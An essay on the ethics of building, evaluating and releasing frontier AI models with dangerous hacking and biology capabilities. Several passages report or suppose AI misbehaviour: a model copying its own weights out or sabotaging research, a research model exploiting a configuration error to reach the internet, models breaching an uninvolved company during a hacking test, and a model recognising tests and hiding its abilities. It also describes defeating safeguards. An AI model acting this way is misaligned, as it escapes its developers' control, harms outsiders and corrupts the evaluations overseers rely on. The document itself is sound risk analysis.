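# The ethics of training, testing and releasing AI systems with dangerous capabilities

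## The stages from training to release and what is decided at each

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes finish a model and then decide it is too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It offered the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

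Developers often create dangerous abilities without setting out to. Training adjusts a language model's numerical parameters, called weights, first so that the model predicts text and later, in reinforcement learning, so that it succeeds at tasks that earn a reward. Engineers do not write in the individual skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer may therefore not learn how dangerous a model is until it has one to test. It may also be unsure what it has made, as OpenAI was when it at first held back its text generator GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls that caution reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 proved harmless. A developer may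 also have reasons to build a powerful model even if it does not sell it. Its engineers can use the model in their own work, and tests on it give some warning of what other developers' models will soon do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. For ethical purposes, six stages are more useful, because each one changes who can access the model, whom it could hurt and how much the developer can undo.

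| Stage | Who can touch the model | Who could come to harm, and by what route | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Research staff | The public, if someone steals the weights or the model acts outside its training environment | It can stop the run, but the weights remain a target for theft |
| Evaluation | Test staff and invited outside testers, often with safeguards reduced | Owners of any system the model reaches during a test; the public, after a theft | It can end the test and deactivate the model, but not reverse an intrusion |
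| Internal deployment | Employees | The company and the public, through misuse by insiders, misaligned actions or theft | It can end the use, but must find and repair whatever the model has changed |
| Trusted access | Vetted outside users | Targets of a vetted user who turns to attack, or of an intruder in that user's account | It can withdraw access, but not the results users already hold |
| Public access | Anyone with an account | Targets of customers who get round the safeguards; anyone a misaligned model harms while working for a customer | It can restrict or withdraw the model, but not the results users already hold |
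| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The public, through misuse that the developer cannot see | Almost nothing, since copies remain in other hands |

The stages are less strictly ordered than they appear in a table. Evaluation starts during training, on snapshots of the unfinished model, and continues after release. A company may also stop permanently at any stage, or give different groups different versions of one model.

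### Before outsiders have access

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that powerful AI differs from most products because it can harm the public before release. Crash tests can wait until just before a car goes on sale, since they protect the buyer and an unsold car hurts nobody. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three routes to harm that a test just before launch would come too late to prevent: outsiders steal the model, employees misuse it, or the model itself pursues aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

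The last of these routes can open during the training run itself. In reinforcement learning, a model may write and run programs in closed-off computing environments, and a gap in the barriers around them gives it a way out. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with the company's largest planned run still on hold. Stopping a run does not remove the risk of theft. METR therefore counts training as much less reversible than use: a company can end the risks of using a model by taking it offline, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company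 holds them.

Evaluation can itself be dangerous, because testers often need to see what a model can do without its protections. Anthropic ran its biological tests partly on a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows. Such testing can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products were disabled as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI later deactivated one of the models involved, an unreleased one (Fortune, 2026), which removed a source of future risk but did not undo the intrusion.

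Internal deployment means more people use a model, and for more tasks. At OpenAI, once a model has passed its review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Anthropic was worried that using Mythos Preview could damage its own infrastructure, so it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. Outsiders can seldom check such decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal ones, even though staff usually get the most advanced systems first.

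### Once outsiders have access

Under trusted access, the developer gives people it has vetted access to a capability, usually under a contract that limits what they may do with it. Vetting can replace technical barriers. Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not automatically block suspicious exchanges, so that defenders could work without interruption. But this also means that a dishonest employee at a partner, or someone who stole that employee's password, would face fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer of a public model.

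With public access, the model still runs on the developer's computers and customers send it requests. The developer can therefore train it to refuse some requests, screen inputs and outputs, close accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Each of these safeguards can fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that one may stop a request that another misses.

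In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them further on chosen examples until the model stops refusing requests, then share the altered copy. The developer sees none of this, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. A leak has the same consequence as a deliberate release, since the developer cannot shut down what others build with the leaked weights, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. Theft during training can therefore put a model straight into the last row of the table.

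Open weights still have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or ministries can run it without sending their data away, and small firms can build on it. Tse and colleagues also note that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that, at the frontier, the added risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But open models are no longer weak. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* accordingly advises developers to offer a model in hosted form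 first, and to publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm.

### Why developers do not simply remove the dangerous ability

An ability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding software vulnerabilities is a clear example. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in a program. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration of the attack. It found a 27-year-old bug this way in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug would let a stranger crash machines over the network. The maintainers needed the report to repair the bug, but an attacker could also have used it to exploit the bug. The two uses differ only in what people do after the model has finished its work, so a model too weak to find the bug would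 help neither the maintainers nor an attacker.

In biology, beneficial and harmful work overlap more in knowledge than in skill. A vaccine researcher has to understand what makes a virus infectious, and so does a person who wants to cause an outbreak. *BioTIER* (2026) observes that models' knowledge of virology and bioengineering has already sped up useful research, and that malicious actors could misuse it. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so "unlearning", which alters a finished model's weights to erase a topic, may also damage related knowledge.

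Developers can instead leave the hazardous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) sensibly counts filtering as successful if the model shows much less of the dangerous knowledge than an unfiltered one, with comparable general knowledge. It is difficult to decide how much to filter out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used two filters as baselines in an experiment on removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped only the articles classed as biology, although unwanted material often appears in articles on other subjects. The strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, and so removed much harmless material. A third method concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a small part of the weights during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. It removed more knowledge of biology than either filter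 for the same loss of other knowledge.

This progress has a practical benefit. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that confining an ability to one part of the weights can yield two models from a single training run, one with the ability for trusted users and one without it for everybody else. But separating the biology of vaccines from the biology of weapons is harder than separating biology from the rest of an encyclopaedia. Removal also may not last. The same paper cites work in which Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, improved in some dual-use abilities with further training on viral genomes it had never seen. The prospects look worse for hacking. If the skill comes from general programming ability, there is no obvious set of documents to leave out.

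Most developers therefore leave the ability in the model and control how it is used. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into three classes: prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities. In models for general release, it plans to block the first class and, in many or most cases, the second. Blocking the second class will also block some requests from honest security researchers.

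### Thresholds, safeguards and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers stop development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add the next set of protections, and that companies often leave no margin for measurement error. A model that crosses a threshold may still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections. A company may also withhold a model when its policy does not require it to, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

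Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely at a given level of ability. They include training a model to refuse, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on access, and physical and digital security around the weights.

Marginal risk is the risk that a decision adds to what would exist without it. Releasing a model adds little risk if criminals can already download an equally capable one, but it may add a great deal otherwise. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend on the baseline. Anthropic compares the help its models would give someone making a biological weapon with the help available from the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. Using the models of 2026 as the baseline would make the same system look safer.

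### Two separate justifications

A developer needs separate justifications for training a model and for releasing it. To justify development, it has to show that building and testing the model is worth the risk to people who will never use it, and that it can keep the weights and the model's actions inside its own systems. The case for deployment is about giving particular users access under particular safeguards. Evidence for one may be useless for the other. For example, a classifier that blocks customers' requests for exploits does nothing against a thief who has copied the weights, and customers with bad intentions can misuse a model even if it runs in the best-guarded data centre.

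OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now sets separate rules for development and release. OpenAI may not release a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

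A company that builds a model in order to sell it loses much of its reason for building it if it can never sell it. But learning what a dangerous model can do may be a good reason to build and test one without being a reason to sell it. Defenders' need for better tools may also be a good reason to share a finished model with them, but it has no bearing on whether the company contained the model adequately during training.

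## When a developer may put other people at risk

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. A driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and nobody expects the driver to ask each pedestrian first. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before exposing someone to it stops violating their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on risk, finds no satisfactory answer in the standard moral theories. A strict right against all risk would forbid driving, while any fixed cut-off looks arbitrary. The entry suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. On this view, a person may put others at risk by driving because they may do the same.

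This reasoning supports AI developers less than it supports drivers, because hardly anyone a developer puts at risk can impose a comparable risk in return. The developer therefore needs another justification. Four tests are common in the literature: whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, whether those exposed have consented, whether risks and gains are fairly shared, and whether the decision could lead to an irreversible loss. A model can pass one test and fail another, and the results can differ between development and deployment.

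### Expected benefit and expected harm

Under the expected value test, a developer should choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A company has built a model that would bring a benefit of 100 on release. There is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a loss of 3,000 after release. A test catches the flaw 80% of the time, and the company then shelves the model and gives up the benefit. Testing delays release, which causes a loss of 5. There is also some chance of a 3,000 loss during the test, for example if the model breaks out of the test environment.

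| | Release untested | Test first, 0.1% chance of loss in the test | Test first, 3% chance of loss in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Expected loss from a flaw after release | −150 | −30 | −30 |
| Expected loss during the test | 0 | −3 | −90 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | −50 | 58 | −29 |

The test catches a flaw in 4% of cases (80% of 5%), so the company releases the model 96% of the time and earns an expected 96. The test misses a flaw in 1% of cases, for an expected loss of 30. If the test itself carried no danger, the plan would be worth 96 − 30 − 5 = 61. The plan therefore breaks even when the chance of loss during the test is about 2% (61 ÷ 3,000).

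If the chance of loss in the test is above 2%, the company would do better to shelve the model untested, an option worth 0 if it can store or delete the weights safely. But testing is still better than releasing the model untested until that chance reaches 3.7%. A company that compares testing only with immediate release could therefore approve a test that it should not run.

The result also depends on what share of flaws the test catches. With a 0.1% chance of loss, the test must catch at least 40% of flaws for the plan to break even. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against trusting the catch rate, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and because a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. If the company believes its test catches 80% of flaws when the true figure is 30%, it will expect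 a gain of 58 when the plan actually has an expected loss of about 15.

A developer deciding whether to train a model has to make this calculation before it knows which abilities will appear, and it must include the risk of theft. If it never releases the model, it gains only from what it learns and from any use of its own. By the time it decides whether to deploy the model, it has test results and a definite group of users, so its estimates have a better basis.

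Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. With so many accidents, chance variation evens out, and the rule will actually save about 100 people a year. Chance does not even out for a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe that could happen only once, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to judge such cases by the average alone.

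### The taxi driver and the burden of proof

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, worries about a loss of this kind. He imagines a family in a taxi when a bridge begins to open ahead of them. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release the language model GPT-5.

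Häggström argues that each of three differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody had a reliable estimate for GPT-5. The possible benefits and harms were both far greater in Altman's case. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk.

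The case shows that a 1% risk can be far too high, and that anyone who wants to risk other people's lives should have to show that the risk is small. It is less convincing about the benefits, because the passengers lose almost nothing by waiting, whereas if AI is delayed, people may die of diseases that a better system would have helped to cure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept that person's "Faust parameter".

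The taxi case also cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, and the unknown probability may be well below 1% or above it. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits, but accepts that others may contest this. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several stronger models, and no catastrophe of the kind he feared has followed. That is some evidence about the probability, but a good outcome does not prove that the release was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse, which is the wrong decision even if the bridge holds.

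Häggström's warning about repeated risks is harder to answer, because someone who accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and for each new model from every other company. At 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is below one half. Any limit on catastrophic risk therefore has to cover all models together. It should also cover training runs and tests, since a disaster could happen during development too.

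In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The developer should count the costs to the rest of society, examine benefits as rigorously as risks, and have independent parties review the result. Benefits ten times the costs might be enough, but 1.1 times would not be, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that margin.

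The plan with the safer test in the worked example falls well short of a factor of ten, since its expected benefit of 96 is only about two and a half times its expected costs of 38. Even if testing were free and perfectly safe, it would have to catch about 94% of flaws for the plan to reach that factor. The choice of ten is a matter of judgement, but margins of this sort are normal in engineering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict, and food regulators have traditionally allowed people a hundredth of the dose that had no visible effect on animals.

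Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence. He places a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing, near the top. Extensive but unsuccessful attempts to bring out dangerous abilities rank below that. When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptably dangerous to patch a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, since the system may have many similar problems. He ranks "vibes", the impression of people who have used the system a little and seen nothing wrong, last.

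A developer can gather better evidence before releasing a model than before training it, when there is no model to test. Before training, it must rely on what it knows about earlier models and about its containment, which would have to hold even if the new model were much more capable than expected. Saunders doubts that anyone will soon understand AI well enough to prove that the risk is acceptable regardless of the benefits. He therefore expects developers to keep weighing risks against benefits, including the help AI systems may give in reducing other risks.

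### Consent

Medical researchers need the informed consent of each volunteer, and a large benefit does not normally entitle them to experiment on someone who has refused. Requiring AI developers to get the same consent from everyone they put at risk would let one person stop any project that affected the whole population. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, shows that giving everyone a veto cannot work even in principle. He slightly endangers pedestrians if he drives, but if he stays in his flat, he slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse on the neighbour below. The pedestrians and the neighbour could all refuse, yet he has to do one or the other.

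Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, observes that the information a person would need to give informed consent to a new technology may not exist, because nobody yet knows the risks. He proposes approval by democratically legitimised bodies instead. Häggström also looks for democratic consent, but thinks it would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2025 he saw no such elections.

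Steel asks for less, arguing that medical researchers in a democracy already have the community's permission if they follow the law, because lawmakers answer to the people. This argument is persuasive for medicine, which legislators have regulated for decades. It is less persuasive for a new kind of AI system that the law barely covers, since the absence of a rule may only mean that legislators have not yet considered the question. A national parliament also cannot consent for people in other countries, whom a stolen model could harm too.

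During development, most people do not know the model exists. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since announcing a powerful model may attract thieves. Saunders replies that a developer can describe hypothetical systems and ask for views before building one. He would also require, at a minimum, that people without money or power at stake take part in the decision. Some campaigners want public consent before development begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

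Once a model is on sale, its users can read the terms and decide whether to accept them. Their consent covers risks to themselves but not risks to others, such as a hospital whose network a user attacks with the model's help.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

Adding up benefits and harms assumes that a gain to one person can cancel a loss to another. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson illustrates the problem with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson argues that a rational manager could refuse to expose one person to so high a risk.

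In the worked example, suppose the company and its customers receive all the benefit and bear the loss from the delay, while outsiders bear every loss from the flaw and the test. The safer plan is still worth 58 in total, but it is worth 91 to the company and its customers and −33 to outsiders.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. During development, the company's leaders decide and stand to benefit, while most of the people exposed do neither, though they may later gain from what the company learns. Deployment spreads the benefits more widely. A bank that uses a model to find weaknesses in its software gains some protection against attackers who use similar models, but a small firm without security staff may face more attacks and get no such help. A developer that justifies deployment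 by its benefits to defenders should therefore check whether the most exposed defenders can use the model.

Compensation could correct some of this unfairness, but only after the harm, and only if the company survives and can pay and someone is left alive to receive the money. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, while society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

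### Precaution against irreversible loss

Under one version of the precautionary principle, a developer should avoid an action that might cause a severe and irreversible loss, even when nobody can estimate the probability. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies this version to AI development. It argues that most writing on AI ethics is about how to give a generally intelligent system the right goals, and so assumes that people should build one. If general intelligence is dangerous in itself, good goals would not remove the danger.

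Saunders relies on a similar asymmetry. He fears the harm from acting more than the harm from waiting, because some failures leave no chance to recover. A company can still release a safe model after a year's delay, but if it loses control of a dangerous one, it may never regain it.

But waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Releasing a useful model next year won't help a patient who dies before then, or a company that criminals have already robbed using a rival's model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt and admits that it would mean giving up beneficial abilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It argues that the danger is large enough to justify a halt, since many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

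The case for precaution is strongest when the possible loss is much larger and harder to repair than any loss that delay could cause. This favours limits on developing systems whose escape or theft could be catastrophic, but gives little reason to stop training an ordinary model. When deploying a model, it favours hosted access over open weights.

Van de Poel is wary of precaution based on imagined scenarios. He gives the example of "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet, which drew attention that more likely problems with nanotechnology deserved. He would rather introduce a technology gradually and learn from what happens. This works well for harms that first appear on a small scale, but it cannot work for a loss after which no one could try again. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore largely about whether small failures of AI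 systems will provide warning before large ones.

### Experiments on the public and risks to bystanders

Van de Poel regards introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it as an experiment on society. He derived sixteen conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly from the main codes for research on human beings. The table takes the seven that bear most directly on the choice between developing and deploying an AI system and applies them to both options.

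| Van de Poel's condition | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | The developer has learned what it can from smaller or existing models | It has finished the laboratory tests that could answer the question |
| Containment of risks | Barriers protect the weights and limit the model's actions | Limits on users and uses keep failures small |
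| Gradual scaling | The developer tests the model between increases in training | It opens access to small groups first |
| Ability to adapt or stop | It can halt the run, but must still guard the weights | It can withdraw a hosted model, but not open weights |
| Approval by a democratically legitimised body | A public authority approves the conditions for training | A public authority approves the conditions for release |
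| Freedom to withdraw | Outsiders cannot opt out of the risk of theft or escape | Users can leave, but the targets of attacks cannot |
| Reversal of harm, or compensation | The developer can repair systems that a test has damaged and pay the owners | It can also pay people whom its customers harm |

Van de Poel treats these conditions as duties that a stronger moral reason can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. They fit deployment better than development, because he designed them for technology entering society. He requires developers to first use all other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. This makes sense if the laboratory is safer than the outside world, as it usually is. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, which made the test itself an experiment on an outside company.

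Medical research has rules for its volunteers but few for bystanders, such as relatives who might catch an infection from a volunteer. Steel notes that US regulations set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent. To close part of this gap, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that the boards that approve research identify and reduce risks to bystanders whenever these exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. The committee tells boards to consider how probable, severe and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research causes it.

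Under SACHRP's approach, a study's risks include a volunteer infecting a relative, but not the relative's rare reaction to a drug taken for the infection, because the drug causes that reaction. A review of an AI hacking test would certainly cover the owners of any computers the model might reach. It is less clear whether it would cover the victims of someone who later stole the model. SACHRP's limits keep a review board's workload manageable, but a developer may still be to blame for harms outside them, because a company that knows thieves want its model's weights can foresee what they might do with them.

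An ethics panel set a stricter standard when it considered a plan to infect volunteers with the Zika virus to study vaccines. Its report, Shah and Kimmelman's *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (2017), would accept risks to third parties only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero". *NIH Ethics Panel Vetoes Zika Human Infection Trials* reports the panel's reasoning that third parties generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it, and that scientists did not fully understand how the virus spread or how long a person stayed infectious. Members of the panel wrote for The Hastings Center that such a trial might be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders, but was not justifiable then.

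Containment can therefore partly replace consent. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* states that researchers who isolate infectious volunteers, and so bring the risk to other people close to zero, may not need those people's permission. An AI developer could defend a dangerous test in the same way if it had strong evidence that the model could not reach outside systems. It could not defend a broad release this way, because the purpose of release is to let people use the model in the outside world.

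Writers disagree about how much protection bystanders deserve. Steel cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds it hard to reconcile bystanders' weaker protection with their having the same moral worth as volunteers. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues for treating the two groups differently because researchers use volunteers as a means to their results but put bystanders at risk without using them. Even if Walen is right about consent, an injury to a bystander is just as bad as one to a volunteer, so the difference gives a developer no reason to take less care.

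### Whether development needs less justification than release

Some people would hold development to a lower standard because a model inside a laboratory can't hurt the public unless someone steals it, it escapes, or the company releases it. In the meantime, the company can still change its mind, and it may learn something that helps to protect people. In the worked example, the safer test has an expected loss of 3, compared with 150 for releasing the model untested, so a much smaller benefit is enough to justify the test.

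The argument is sound when containment is strong, but only because the risk is then small. Calling the harm "potential" adds nothing, since releasing a model also creates only potential harm, as most users will never attack anyone. If the chance of a loss during the test rises to 3%, the expected loss from testing is 90, almost as much as the benefit of a successful release.

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, is the clearest counterexample. It was part of development, yet some of the physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Saunders can accept the test because he believes calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less satisfied, and quotes the physicists' own report, which found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked an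 experimental basis. They disagree about how strong the evidence was, but neither would have accepted weak evidence just because Trinity was a test.

The argument also leaves out the effect of training on the later decision about release. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to sell it. Saunders recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify whether the company would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed to reducing the risk first. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, which is at that level, with protections that may be sufficient. But it would have been a mistake to assume, when approving the training of such a model, that it would stay in the laboratory.

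A developer that intends to sell a model should count the likely risks of release when deciding whether to train it. A developer that builds a model only to study it can leave those risks out if it has made a later sale difficult, for instance by giving an outside body a veto. It must still protect people who do not know about the experiment and cannot leave it. The Zika panel asked for a risk near zero because some people were in that position.

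## Whether to train a system that may be dangerous

A developer has to decide whether to start a large training run without knowing which abilities the new model will have. It knows what its last model could do, how much more computing power it will use this time, and how well it guards its computers. By the time it finds out what the new model can do, it will already have weights that other people may want to steal.

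### Reasons to go ahead

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, names defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and Pachocki expects some of them to pursue their own goals. Defenders will then need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue systems in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

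Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this argument circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is circular if the same companies create both the danger and the remedy. But if criminals or a hostile state will have such a model anyway, defenders do need a good one, so the argument depends on a forecast of whether they will. Pachocki also writes that defenders have little time to secure critical systems with the best models now available. That is a reason to share existing models with defenders, but it supports a new training run only if those models are too weak for the job.

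Researchers can study some dangers only in a system that has them. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent until developers trained models that reasoned in writing.

The benefits may also be very large, and Pachocki hopes for new therapies and material abundance. But most of these benefits come only when people use the model. Suppose a model that is as useful as its developer hopes would be worth 100 to society after release. If it has a 70% chance of being that useful and, if it is, a 50% chance of being safe enough to release, the expected benefit of the training run is 35. The risk of theft, however, begins as soon as the weights exist.

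### Reasons to hold back

Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and he finds the results harder to interpret as models improve. Anthropic once hoped to manage this uncertainty with a sixfold safety "buffer" between the models it tested and the level at which they would become dangerous. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise number. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it hard to rule out that even a finished model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but it relied on subjective judgement more than it would have liked.

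OpenAI also learned only during training that one of its models might be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, a model still in training, might have reached that level for hacking. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after that. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the determination.

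A developer needs its security in place before the weights exist, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard at the time had to withstand. It reasoned that amateurs seeking biological weapons were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That may be right about amateurs, but it is a poor basis for securing a model so capable that a single stolen copy could be disastrous.

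Once a company has finished a model, it is also under pressure to use it, which can affect how it interprets its own rules. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if its contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The change may well be sensible, and Anthropic published its reasons, but a company that has already paid for a model is badly placed to decide what should count as too dangerous. It would do better to settle the definition before training. Companies can resist the pressure, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from public release.

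### Smaller runs, filtered data and narrower systems

A developer that is unsure about a large training run can start with a smaller one. OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, and in the meantime the company used smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

A developer can also divide a large training run into steps and test the model after each one. Anthropic's 2024 rules called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A run with 64 times the effective compute of the previous model contains three such steps (4 × 4 × 4), which gives the developer two chances to stop before the end. A dangerous ability could still appear between checks, but a developer that finds one after the first step has a much weaker model to guard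 than one that finds it after the last.

Before training a system, a developer has to decide whether to filter its training data. A developer that filters has less to justify, but it must still answer for the abilities that remain, because filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking.

Developers also have some choice about which skills to train. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but the company prioritizes automating AI research, including alignment research. Kahn reports that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company is thus pursuing one of the three abilities it lists as most likely to cause severe harm, the others being in biology and hacking.

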